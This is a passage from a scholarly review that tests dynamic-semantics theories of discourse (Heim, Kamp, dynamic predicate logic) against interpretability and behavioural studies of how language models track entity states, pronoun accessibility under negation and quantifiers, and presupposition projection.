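One group of these heads seemed to hold the pointer. To test this, the researchers copied only the group's attention pattern, which determines the positions the heads read from, from a second text whose answer was in a different position. In the coin example, this should make the model read from the first pair instead of the second and answer "the coin". The score of the object in that position rose by 6.79. When the second text had the same positions but different objects, the score of its answer rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore select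 a position and don't carry the object itself.

The evidence is weaker for the other models. Their circuits also recovered most of the full models' accuracy, but direct edits to the indexes gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the index that the heads were searching for redirected their attention in 47% of texts, compared with 6% for a random edit. In Gemma 3 12B, it did so in only 4%, fewer than with a random edit. In most of the experiments, all four models had to follow only one swap. The patterns of information flow persisted when Oh and Demberg added more boxes and a second, irrelevant swap, but a chain of swaps affecting the same box would be a much harder test.

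On this account, the model keeps a record of what changed and applies it later. That record is closer to Heim's context change potential, a function from one state to the next, than to a file.

### Small models that combine updates

Transformers can learn to compute an updated state after every step if their training demands it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order. (Li and Andreas had also worked on the beaker study.)

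A transformer that applies the moves one at a time needs at least one layer for each move. A faster method is to group the moves. For example, "swap 1 and 2, then swap 2 and 3" sends the contents of 1 to 3, of 2 to 1 and of 3 to 2, whatever the contents are. One layer can combine neighbouring moves into pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and so on. The number of moves covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves (2⁷ = 128). Li and colleagues call this the *associative algorithm* because it relies on (ab)(cd) giving the same result as applying a, b, c and d in order.

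If the model works one move at a time, the number of steps for which a probe can find the current order should grow steadily from layer to layer, whereas with grouping it should roughly double with each layer. Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern, and patching gave a matching result. Some models used a variant that first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used grouping to work out the rest. These models usually did worse than the others on longer sequences. No model showed any sign of step-by-step simulation.

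Dynamic predicate logic allows the same grouping, since it can combine several sentences into one relation before applying it to an assignment. The intermediate results in the small models are maps from any starting order to a final one, so these models compose updates much as the logic does.

It makes sense that the larger models in the box experiments don't update a stored state after each sentence. The small models had to produce the new order after every move, while ordinary text rarely lists the contents of every box after every sentence. Tang and colleagues also suspect that naming the objects offers a shortcut that bare rearrangements don't. Li and colleagues leave open whether pretrained models use the associative algorithm for situations described in ordinary language.

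### How many changes can a fixed number of layers follow?

Even with grouping, longer sequences need more layers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain why this is probably unavoidable in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. If five friends each hold a coin and keep trading coins in pairs, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute who ends up with which coin after every possible sequence of trades, however long, unless the conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is false. This conjecture, widely believed in complexity theory, is that circuits of constant depth can't solve every problem that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

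Merrill and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to several *state-space models*, a rival architecture, even though these models pass a running state from token to token. A small change to the architecture removes the limit by letting each input determine how the state is transformed.

The limit concerns texts of unbounded length and has little bearing on a single swap. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a transformer with a given number of layers can handle on this kind of problem. With 32 layers it can handle up to 107 symbols, and with 80 layers up to 440,000. On these figures, every four extra layers double the length. The limit doesn't apply to four objects at all, because constant-depth circuits can track them, so it can't explain why the models in Xin's experiment, with four letters in four boxes, did no better than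 chance after four or more swaps.

Knowing what a transformer could compute with ideal weights doesn't help much in predicting what it learns. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) points out that, for each class of problems theorists have proposed, transformers learn some problems inside the class and some outside it.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that if a model computes each new state from the previous one, the new state has to be in a deeper layer. A model that updated its state after each sentence would therefore eventually run out of layers. The shallow layers at later tokens also can't use a state stored in a deep layer. In one of the paper's examples, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said that the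 bank very likely had a cash machine. Based on an earlier experiment with Gemma 2 9B, Mozer and colleagues attribute such errors to the model reaching an interpretation in layers too deep for later tokens to use it in time.

Recurrent models, which rewrite a running state as they read, may be closer to what the fourth prediction describes. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained small networks to give the exact chess position after a sequence of moves from real games. At about 3 million and 8 million parameters, the recurrent models did much better than a transformer.

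### Writing the state down

Transformers can get around the problem with layers by writing out their reasoning. Once a model has written "Box A now contains the key", the new state is part of the text, and the model can start the next step from the first layer.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two Qwen models a small file system in which some files were locked. The models had to move only the unlocked log files. They were occasionally told that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now on or off, so they had to combine the original setting with every later switch.

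Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a log file broke the rule. With reasoning before each command, the rate fell to about 2%. Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt made almost no further difference in eight-turn episodes but helped in sixteen-turn episodes. The content of the reasoning mattered, since an equal number of dots in its place gave no benefit.

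Old notes could even make errors more likely. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the next message switched its lock status. When the model had to act without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of these cases if it could see its old note and in 10 if it couldn't.

The models' direct answers about the locks fit retrieval on demand. Mouseli and Moayedi measured how well these answers distinguished locked from unlocked files, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when nothing had changed since the text last stated the setting. When later switches had reversed the setting, it scored 0.28, so it tended to report the old value. Reasoning raised this to 0.77. The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, combines ordinary attention with recurrent layers but scored only 0.56 after a reversal, with or without reasoning.

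### Does the timing matter?

Defenders of the theories can reply that retrieval on demand contradicts only the extra assumption about timing. Similarly, a spreadsheet that recalculates a cell only when someone looks at it shows the same numbers as one that recalculates everything at once.

This is a good reply to Oh and Demberg's result, since their models change the index as the swap requires, but late. It doesn't explain the error with the remove tag. CodeLlama loses the hat from Box 3 because of an instruction about Box 0, and a model that applied the correct updates on any schedule wouldn't make that error. Nor would it report a lock's old setting after a switch, so in both cases the model computes the wrong state.

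Accepting the reply also means giving up much of the state claim. If only the final answers matter, only the behavioural claim remains, which can be tested without a probe.

The two methods may differ less in ordinary prose. A box text has one question, at the end. In a story, a reader has to work out what almost every pronoun or definite phrase refers to, such as who "he" is or which guitar is "the guitar". To predict the next words well, a model has to work out many of these references as it goes along. Even a model that retrieves information only when needed would therefore do so in nearly every sentence, building many partial states during the text, each with only the facts it needed at that point.

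People don't seem to keep a perfect running state either. When Drożdż and Heilbron asked readers for an object's final location, they were right 87.2% of the time for stories with one object in one place, but 65.0% of the time for stories in which three objects moved among three places. Accuracy didn't clearly depend on how recently the story had mentioned the object, so the difficulty came from the number of things to track. Drożdż and Heilbron leave open whether the mechanisms researchers have found in box tasks also operate when models read stories like these.

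### Learning about a world and changing it

The box tasks also differ from the classic examples in what their sentences do. "He feeds it" gives the reader more information about a situation that stays the same. "Swap the contents of Box A and Box B" describes a change in the situation itself. If s is the set of possibilities that a text has left open, the two kinds of update look like this:

- **Learning that φ is true:** s becomes {w ∈ s | φ is true in w}
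- **A change a:** s becomes {a(w) | w ∈ s}, where a(w) is the situation that results when the change happens in w

Suppose a coin is in either Box 1 or Box 2. "The coin is in Box 2" removes one of the two possibilities. "Somebody tips Box 1 into Box 2" removes neither, but it turns both into situations where the coin is in Box 2. After either sentence, the reader knows where the coin is now, but only the first reveals where it was before. Treating a change as new information about an unchanged situation can leave no possibilities at all. If we have already read that the coin is in Box 1, processing "It is now in Box 2" this way removes the only possibility left.

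The classic theories mainly describe how a listener gains information. In Heim's theory, a sentence can add file cards and rule out possible worlds, but later sentences can't restore a world that has been ruled out. Dynamic predicate logic can overwrite the value of a variable, but this only changes which individual the variable stands for. It doesn't represent a change in the situation, such as a coin being moved.

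*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by difficulty in a way that helps to locate this difference. The examples about coins are additions:

| Kind of update | In a program | In a text |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | The coin is in Box 4, and nobody moves it. |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Somebody moves the coin to Box 2. |
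| Change relative to the current value | x = x + 5 | Somebody moves the coin five boxes along. |
| Copy or swap | x, y = y, x | Somebody swaps the coin and the key. |

Learning belongs to the easiest level. The reader only has to record whether each possibility is still open, and a possibility that has been ruled out is never restored. Transformers should be well suited to such updates. Under one common model of their arithmetic, transformers with fixed numerical precision can handle exactly the write-once level for texts of any length. The limit that Merrill and colleagues describe concerns the hardest level, so it doesn't apply to a transformer that only has to accumulate information, as Heim's reader does. Working out which possibilities a complicated sentence rules out can still be hard.

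Current models show a similar division. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Most of the evidence against incremental updating therefore comes from a kind of text that wasn't the main subject of the classic theories. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Oh and Demberg tested whether a model combines facts about an unchanging situation, such as "The key is in the same box as the coin" and "The coin is in Box 2", before anyone asks where the key is.

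In one discouraging anecdote, Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer their guesses with "higher" or "lower". It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70. The hidden number isn't supposed to change, so each reply should only narrow the range, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. One conversation proves little, though, and the model may never have picked a number.

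Discourse representation theory can treat change as learning. Kamp and Reyle's 1993 textbook gives events and times their own discourse referents, so a DRS can record that the coin is in Box A at one time and in Box B at a later time. Both conditions stay true, so no later sentence has to overwrite either. But the DRS is then a history, and a reader has to search it for the latest entry to find out where the coin is now.

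## Do models respect the limits that negation and quantifiers place on pronouns?

A plain list of the entities in a text could satisfy several of the predictions so far, but not the fifth, that negation and quantifiers prevent later pronouns from referring to entities introduced within their scope.

The accessibility rules make a prediction for each of the texts below, and English agrees with only four of them:

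| Construction | Text | Can the last pronoun refer back, by the rules? | And in English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The farmer doesn't own a cow. It is in the meadow. | No | No |
| "Every" | Every farmer went home. He was tired. | No | No |
| Conditional | If Ana owns a donkey, she feeds it. It is grey. | No | No |
| Disjunction | Either there is a bathroom, or it is upstairs. | No | No |
| Disjunction with "no" | Either there is no bathroom, or it is upstairs. | No | Yes |
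| Double negation | It is not true that the farmer doesn't own a cow. It is in the meadow. | No | Yes |

In dynamic predicate logic, "every" and "or" are tests, just like negation and "if", so the pronoun fails for much the same reason in every row. The clause for disjunction is:

⟦φ ∨ ψ⟧ = {⟨g,h⟩ | h = g, and there is a k such that ⟨h,k⟩ ∈ ⟦φ⟧ or ⟨h,k⟩ ∈ ⟦ψ⟧}

Both halves start from the same assignment, h, so the second half can't use a value that the first half sets. A model that has learned English well should therefore agree with the theories in the first four rows and disagree with them in the last two.

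### Negation in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3 on contrasts from Karttunen's work. In each pair, only the first opening introduces a cake:

- "Michael baked a cake" and "Michael didn't bake a cake"
- "Michael baked a cake" and "Michael wants to bake a cake"
- "I know that Michael baked a cake" and "I doubt that Michael baked a cake"
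- "Michael managed to bake a cake" and "Michael failed to bake a cake"

A model that respects the contrast should find "It was the best thing at the picnic" more likely after the first opening. But the two openings could make many other continuations more or less likely too. Schuster and Linzen therefore compared this continuation, R, with a control, N, that doesn't refer to a cake ("It's not a big deal"). For each opening C, they calculated

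P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))

For three of the contrasts, almost every item had a higher ratio after the opening with a cake. For "know" and "doubt", the models performed at about chance, and people were also less consistent. Many accepted "It is very noisy at night" after "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", apparently taking the noise as a reason for the doubt.

A model could get these good results without representing referents at all. It might have learned only that remarks like "It's not a big deal" often follow "didn't" and "failed". The second experiment removed this shortcut by putting a noun that introduces a referent and one that doesn't in the same text, such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The next sentence could be about "the dog" or "the cat", and the model should prefer "the dog".

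People chose correctly for almost all items. GPT-3 did better than chance on all four contrasts but was not reliable. Schuster and Linzen also checked whether a model chose correctly in all four versions of a text, with the nouns and the two halves in either order. GPT-3 did so only slightly more than half the time. That is far better than guessing, which would succeed about once in sixteen tries, but a system that applied a rule wouldn't depend on the order. The smallest GPT-2 often ignored the context, preferring the same noun in all four versions in 52.3% of cases, compared with 7% for GPT-3.

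The models made similar errors when they wrote the next sentence themselves. About 21% of the time, GPT-3 referred back to the noun that had not introduced an entity. For instance, after a text in which Chris "failed to knit a bag", it wrote that the bag was not stuffed. Some of these cases may not be mistakes, because a sentence like "The bag was too complicated" could acceptably describe the bag Chris had planned. A single annotator judged what each phrase referred to.

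### One dog, two dogs or none

Zhu and Frank's test *LIEDER*, which found that models often treat two dogs as one, repeats the same noun in both halves of the opening. This gives four openings and two continuations:

| Opening | "The dog is very cute" | "The dogs are very cute" |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't. | Good | Bad |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark does. | Good | Bad |
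| Both own a dog. | Bad | Good |
| Neither owns a dog. | Bad | Bad |

Each of the three good combinations should be more probable than each of the five bad ones. Seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT series nearly always assigned a higher probability to "The dog is very cute" after an opening with one dog than after an opening with none. However, the openings also differ in how many negative words they contain, as in Schuster and Linzen's first experiment.

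The models' main difficulty was with the opening that introduces two dogs. In 75% of items, people rated the singular continuation higher when John had the only dog than when the opening introduced two. Llama 3 70B was the only model that beat chance on this comparison. Accuracy improved when the opening said that Mark owned "a different dog". The models therefore seem to have miscounted the referents, which is a separate problem from letting a pronoun refer to something introduced only under negation.

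*LIEDER* also offers a partial explanation for GPT-3's dependence on order. All the models, like people, tended to prefer "The dog is very cute" when the sentence introducing the dog came immediately before it. A new analysis of Schuster and Linzen's data found that their models also did better when the introducing clause was closer to the continuation. Some apparent failures to apply the rule may therefore come from a preference for recent referents, which accessibility allows but doesn't explain.

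### "A", "every" and "if"

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, tested quantifiers, conditionals and disjunction as well as negation. They used six models: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version, and OpenAI's babbage-002 and davinci-002. They asked 104 people to choose the more acceptable of two texts, and used the answers of the 85 who passed the attention checks.

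For "every", comparing how likely "He dreamed of the harvest" is after "A farmer worked in the field" and after "Every farmer worked in the field" would be too easy a test. A model could pass by disliking "he" anywhere after "every farmer". But "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest" is fine, because the pronoun is still within the scope of "every". Zhu and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's probability drops when the pronoun moves into a new sentence, and checked whether it drops more with "every" than with "a":

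p("a", one sentence) − p("a", two sentences) < p("every", one sentence) − p("every", two sentences)

This difference of differences was in the predicted direction in about 75% of items for the Llama models. The GPT models scored lower but still above chance, and people scored close to 100%. So the models treat "a" and "every" differently, as the theories require.

One possible complication is that "Every child climbed a tree. It was very tall" is acceptable if all the children climbed the same tree. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) reports that most of the small models tested on English favoured the interpretation with different trees, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", however, several models favoured the interpretation that people find harder. Experiments on pronouns therefore need to check how a model interprets the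 first sentence before they count an accepted pronoun as an error.

With "if" and "whenever", the models did even better than people. They almost always preferred "It is a big one" after "John owns a donkey, and he beats it" to the same continuation after "If John owns a donkey, he beats it". But when the continuation was "He also feeds it", the models still preferred it after the plain statement, while people preferred it after the conditional.

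The "he" in that continuation breaks no rule, at least in this example, because John is a name and Kamp puts names in the outermost box. People also accepted the "it", which the rules forbid. They probably took the second sentence as a further remark about what happens if John owns a donkey. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people favour "he" because it refers to the subject of the previous sentence. These points make the models' agreement with the theory less impressive. The models may assign a higher probability to a statement of fact when it follows another statement of fact, whichever pronoun comes next.

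### What "in fact" and "either" change

For negation, Zhu and colleagues compared three openings: "The farmer owned a cow", "The farmer didn't own a cow", and "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow". The continuation was "it was away on the meadow", with or without "in fact" at the start.

| Comparison | People | The six models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or negated opening | Prefer plain | All prefer plain |
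| Doubly negated or negated opening | Prefer doubly negated | Three have trouble, and both 8B Llamas prefer negated |
| Plain or negated, with "in fact" | Prefer plain | All prefer negated |
| Doubly negated or negated, with "in fact" | Prefer doubly negated | Most prefer doubly negated |

"In fact" doesn't affect what "it" can refer to, and the phrase didn't affect people's preferences. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on particular words instead of tracking the scope of negation.

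That conclusion goes slightly beyond what was measured. The score adds up the surprisal of every word in the continuation, apparently including "in fact", which follows naturally from "The farmer didn't own a cow" but oddly from "The farmer owned a cow". Those two words alone could produce the reversal, even if the model still assigns "it" a lower probability after the negated opening. Scoring the continuation only from "it" onwards would settle this.

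The disjunctions have a similar problem. The sentences differ throughout, so the researchers couldn't hold either the opening or the continuation constant. They used a score that measures how much more probable a sentence s is than its words would be separately:

SLOR(s) = (log p_m(s) − Σ log p_u(w)) / |s|

Here p_m(s) is the model's probability for the sentence s, p_u(w) is how common the token w is in general, and |s| is the number of tokens in s.

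All the models gave "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" a higher score than the unacceptable alternatives. Removing "either" doesn't change the meaning, but the models no longer reliably preferred the sentence to "There was no manuscript, and it was hidden by the librarian". They also scored the version without "either" lower than "Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian". People had no clear preference between these last two, so the theory may distinguish them too sharply.

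"Either" makes a later "or" much easier to predict. The score corrects only for how common each word is, so any sentence with "either … or" scores higher, whatever its pronouns refer to. These results show that comparing whole sentences is a poor way to test accessibility, but they are weaker evidence about whether a model represents it.

### Exceptions that semanticists know about

Double negation and the sentences about bathrooms turn out to be versions of one problem. The second half of "Either there is no bathroom, or it is upstairs" matters only if the first half is false, so a reader can interpret it with the first half negated:

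¬∃x bathroom(x) ∨ (¬¬∃x bathroom(x) ∧ upstairs(x))

The basic theories don't let two negations cancel out in a way that would make the right-hand side introduce a bathroom and then describe it as upstairs.

According to *The Anaphoric Potential of Indefinites under Negation and Disjunction* (Hofmann 2019), Krahmer and Muskens pointed out in 1995 that the standard versions of all three theories fail on such sentences. Their amended discourse representation theory gives each DRS both a positive and a negative meaning. Negation swaps the two, so a second negation swaps them back. *Double Negation, Excluded Middle and Accessibility in Dynamic Semantics* (Gotham 2019) instead proposes interpreting a text together with certain additional formulas, which let two negations cancel in a controlled way.

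Hofmann proposes a larger change, in which "a bathroom" always introduces a referent, even under negation, along with a record of the possible worlds where that referent exists. A pronoun can then refer to something under a negation unless its existence would have to be both denied and presupposed in the same worlds. "There is no bathroom. It is upstairs" violates this condition, but the version with "or" doesn't, because its two halves describe different possibilities. If this theory is right, the horse test should find a referent for the horse, marked as unavailable, even in a model without nested boxes.

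*Modal subordination* is another exception. In "He does not own a horse. It would eat too much", "would" continues the supposition that he owns a horse, which the first sentence only suggests. In the late 1980s, Craige Roberts extended discourse representation theory to interpret such sentences as if they were still inside the box for the supposition. Hofmann's proposal builds on a later analysis by Matthew Stone, which also tracks the worlds in which a referent exists.

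*Telescoping* is a similar phenomenon with quantifiers. In "Every player chooses a pawn. He puts it on square one", the second sentence continues to describe each player in turn. Zhu and colleagues cite telescoping as a likely reason people prefer "He also feeds it" after a conditional.

A plural pronoun can also refer to a whole collection. Keshet and Abney (2024) point out in *Intensional anaphora* that after "Everyone is eating a cheeseburger", a speaker can add "They are very large", meaning the cheeseburgers. After "Andrea might be eating a cheeseburger", a speaker can't add either "It is very large" or "They are very large".

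Andrea's cheeseburger may not exist, but that doesn't fully explain why a pronoun can't refer back to it. Suppose everyone knows the five candidates in an election. "There might already be a winner. She is a woman" is still wrong, even though every possible winner exists. However, "There must be some sort of animal in the shed" can be followed by "It's making quite a racket". Keshet and Abney propose that a pronoun depends on the description that introduced its referent, and that something must fit this description in every world the text leaves open. In the shed example, every such world has an animal in the shed, but in the election example, some worlds have no winner yet.

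Their theory labels each stored description so that it can be retrieved to interpret a later pronoun. This would suit a transformer quite well, since attention can still access the description's words. A model that retrieves descriptions when it needs them could get these examples right without keeping a list of permitted referents.

Some critics think repairing the rules one by one is a mistake. Elliott (2020), in *Towards a principled logic of anaphora*, repeats a common objection that dynamic semantics gets the right pattern only by tailoring the meaning of each logical word to fit it. Lewis (2020), in *Anaphora and negation*, takes the many exceptions as a reason to remove the rules from semantics altogether and explain pronouns through general principles of cooperative conversation. On this view, "He doesn't own a horse. It is grey" is bad for roughly the same reason as a pointless or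 contradictory remark.

If accessibility belongs to the meaning of "not" and "every", a language model that has learned English should have some signal for it. But if Lewis is right, the model could get the same results from its general knowledge of what people say next, and a search for a separate signal might find nothing.

### How models process "not"

In 2026, several groups studied how language models process negation internally. The smallest model they studied was GPT-2 Small. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of negation mostly to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation in the researchers' own sentences, but slightly more sensitive in an outside dataset.

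*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a model could complete a prompt like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It could start from animals in general and then *suppress* the amphibians, or it could *construct* a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly favours words such as "mammal".

On prompts of this kind, six models chose the correct answer from two options only 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 92% to 97% without the negation. Yet adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. Attention in the later layers contributed to the errors by promoting words that commonly go with "amphibian". When the researchers restricted this attention, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%.

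The rest of the mechanism, which they studied in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, has roughly three steps:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the word it negates. A simple classifier could detect the negation there almost perfectly by layer 4.
2. In the middle layers, attention moves a combined representation to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", it favours "solid".
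3. Later layers turn this into an answer, such as the name of a metal.

In Llama, Zhou and colleagues found words related to the negated concept ("solid" for "not gas") among the most strongly promoted words in over 80% of examples, and words for the original concept among the most strongly suppressed in over 30%. Both figures used the same lenient criterion, which required only one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers. Llama therefore seems to handle negation mainly by constructing the negated concept, and partly by suppressing the original one.

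*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In Gemma 3 12B, attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" became weaker, other heads promoted city names in general, and some neurons promoted a particular city, such as Paris. The cities these neurons promoted were similar whatever the answer to the question without "not", so the model was not working out which cities were left after excluding Madrid.

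The effect passed through a signal at the end of the prompt that had nearly the same direction across questions. Subtracting it restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were too weak to overcome its confidence in "Madrid". GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also often repeated their original answers, changing them in only 48% and 60% of cases on average. These questions are strange, though, and a person might reasonably read the "not" as a typo.

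The two studies' results may differ because their prompts do. "Not gas" has an obvious opposite that a model can construct, while "not the capital of Spain" has none. Neither study includes a later pronoun, and "an amphibian" in "not an amphibian" wouldn't introduce a referent even without the "not".

The closest any of this work comes to discourse is a November study of whether one sentence follows from another. In Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, a model reads an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and has to classify a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" as true, false or unknown. The proposed algorithm is:

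r = m · p₁ · p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are −1 for a negated sentence and +1 otherwise, and m is 1 if both sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The claim is true if r is +1, false if r is −1 and unknown if r is 0. Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find linear subspaces for these values. The table gives the share of swaps at the end of the claim that had the predicted effect, using the worst result across several controls:

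| Value swapped | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assumption is negated | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Whether the claim is negated | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| Whether both have the same polarity (p₁ · p₂) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Whether they describe the same event (m) | 90.7% | 88.4% |

Doan and colleagues found the subspace for relative polarity using only "did not", but it also worked for "failed to" and "it is not the case that". This is encouraging, because Karttunen's examples show that a reader can't rely on spotting "not". But when both sentences describe the same event, the answer is always "true" if their polarities match and "false" if they differ. The subspace may therefore hold the model's answer instead of anything about negation, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. The subspace's value no longer worked reliably when they took it from a pair of sentences about different events.

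The study also leaves out quantifiers. Given the assumption "No one visited PlaceA", its algorithm would label the claim that John visited PlaceA "unknown", although the assumption makes it false. And because its sentences use only names, the study can't test whether negation stops a later pronoun from referring back to an indefinite.

Only one of the 2026 studies directly tests scope, the part of a sentence that a negation affects. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave GPT-J 6B and Qwen3-4B ten worked examples of a task and extracted a vector summarising the task from the activations. To see if the vector would make the model do the task without examples, they either added it to the model's activation or replaced the activation with it. This worked in roughly 80% to 90% of cases at the best layers when the task was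 to find the negative word in a sentence, but in at most about half when the task was to mark the words in its scope.

This suggests that these models can find a negation more easily than they can find its scope. It doesn't show that they ignore scope when they read, since most people who understand negation well have never had to mark its scope in a sentence.

### Looking for accessibility itself

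No published study seems to have located accessibility in a model's activations. Zhu and colleagues describe their work as purely behavioural and leave the internal mechanisms to future research. The mechanisms found in 2026 concern which word to produce or whether a claim is true, and neither determines what a pronoun can refer to. For example, the two delegate sentences are equally true, but "She registered" can follow only "A delegate arrived".

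Nobody seems to have run behavioural tests of these constructions on the leading models of late 2026 either, so those models may no longer make the errors with double negation. The newest study of how models link phrases to their antecedents, by Zhang and colleagues, varies distance, prominence and how much time passes in the story, but not negation or quantifiers. The largest model it tests has 24 billion parameters. One obstacle to testing the leading models is that the scores require the probability of each word in a given text, which companies often don't provide for their best models.

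A full version of the probing and patching experiment with the delegates could go like this:

1. Train a linear probe to tell available referents from unavailable ones, using only texts with and without negation. Apply it at the first word of the next sentence, as in the horse test.
2. Test the probe on "every" and "if". In the theories, these words close off a referent just as "not" does, so the same signal should appear. A probe that had merely learned to detect negation would fail, because "Every farmer owns a donkey" contains none.
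3. Swap the activations in the probe's direction between the two delegate sentences. "She registered" should become less likely after the first and more likely after the second, while the answer to "Did a delegate arrive?" should remain "yes" for both.
4. Repeat all this on an untrained copy of the model, and score only the words from the pronoun onwards.

The third step matters most because it separates accessibility from truth. If the swap also changed the answer to the question, the probe would have detected something more like Doan and colleagues' polarity signal.

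Changing the word order can also show whether a model is only tagging words as negated. In "The farmer doesn't own a donkey", the negation comes first, so a decoder can mark "donkey" as negated while processing that word. CodeLlama's "remove" tag is likewise at the object's name. In "That the farmer owns a donkey is false", the word "false" comes too late to mark the noun, so the model has to record the change at a later word or work it out when it reaches the pronoun. Under all three theories, "it" cannot refer to the donkey after either sentence, so a model that rejects "It is grey" after the first but accepts it after the second would be tagging words.

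## Do models carry presuppositions and possibilities through a sentence as the theories say?

The last of the six predictions was that a model interprets each part of a sentence against that part's local context. Local contexts explain why "If Theo's wife is happy, he is happy" presupposes that Theo has a wife, while "If Theo has a wife, his wife is happy" doesn't. Working out which presuppositions a sentence inherits from its parts is called the *projection problem*.

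In 1983, Irene Heim proposed a solution that uses little more than the rules for updating a context. It makes a well-known wrong prediction, which is useful here because a model can't match both the theory and speakers' judgments.

### Local contexts

These examples need no assignments, so a context c can be just a set of possible worlds. As before, c[φ] is the context after an update with φ. Geurts (1996), in *Local Satisfaction Guaranteed*, gives the rules in roughly this form:

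- **Simple sentence.** c[φ] contains the worlds in c where φ is true.
- **Presupposition.** If φ presupposes p, then c[φ] is defined only if p is true in every world in c.
- **Conditional.** c[if φ, then ψ] = c − (c[φ] − c[φ][ψ])

The last rule removes the worlds where φ is true and ψ is false. To find them, we update c with φ and then update the result with ψ. So ψ's local context is c[φ], and ψ's presupposition has to hold there but need not hold in c.

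For "If Theo has a wife, his wife is happy", the steps are:

1. Updating c with "Theo has a wife" leaves only worlds where he has one.
2. "His wife is happy" presupposes that he has a wife. This is true throughout the local context, so the update is defined.
3. The rule removes the worlds where Theo's wife is unhappy from c. Worlds where he has no wife stay.

These steps work whatever c contains, so the whole sentence doesn't presuppose that Theo has a wife.

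Now take "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife":

1. Updating c with "Theo hates sonnets" leaves only worlds where he hates them.
2. "So does his wife" presupposes that he has a wife, so he must have one in all of these worlds.
3. The update therefore works as long as c contains no world where Theo hates sonnets and has no wife.

According to the rules, the sentence presupposes only that *if* Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. But people normally conclude that he has a wife, whatever he thinks of sonnets:

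| Possible world | Do Heim's rules allow it in c? | Do people leave it open? |
|---|---|---|
| Theo hates sonnets and has a wife. | Yes | Yes |
| Theo hates sonnets and has no wife. | No | No |
| Theo doesn't hate sonnets and has a wife. | Yes | Yes |
| Theo doesn't hate sonnets and has no wife. | Yes | No |

Geurts named this mismatch the *proviso problem*, because the predicted presupposition comes with a condition that nobody notices. It would be easy to add a rule that hearers drop the condition, but Geurts objects that the update rules would then no longer explain what people presuppose, which was the attraction of the theory. The added rule would also give the wrong result for "If Theo is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", which seems to presuppose only that Theo has a wetsuit if he is a diver.

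Heim also hoped that the truth conditions of words like "and" and "if" would determine their update rules. Simons, in *On Heim's approach to the Projection Problem for Presuppositions*, explains why Soames rejected this in 1989. For "A and B", updating with B first removes the same worlds as updating with A first, but it creates different local contexts, so Heim has to stipulate the order. A decoder can use only the current and earlier words, so when it processes "his wife", the "if" clause is available but later text is not. Evidence that it uses the "if" clause there would therefore do little to support Heim's theory over its rivals.

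Simons also doubts that people carry out all of these updates. Singh (2014), in *A Note on Local Accommodation*, gives the example "John doesn't have a wetsuit. Therefore, he's not going to bring his wetsuit." Adding the assumption that John has a wetsuit to the main context would contradict the first sentence. In Heim's theory, a hearer can instead add it just to the temporary context under the negation, a step called *local accommodation*. Simons finds it rather implausible that people really use such procedures beyond the simplest cases.

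### Replies to the proviso problem

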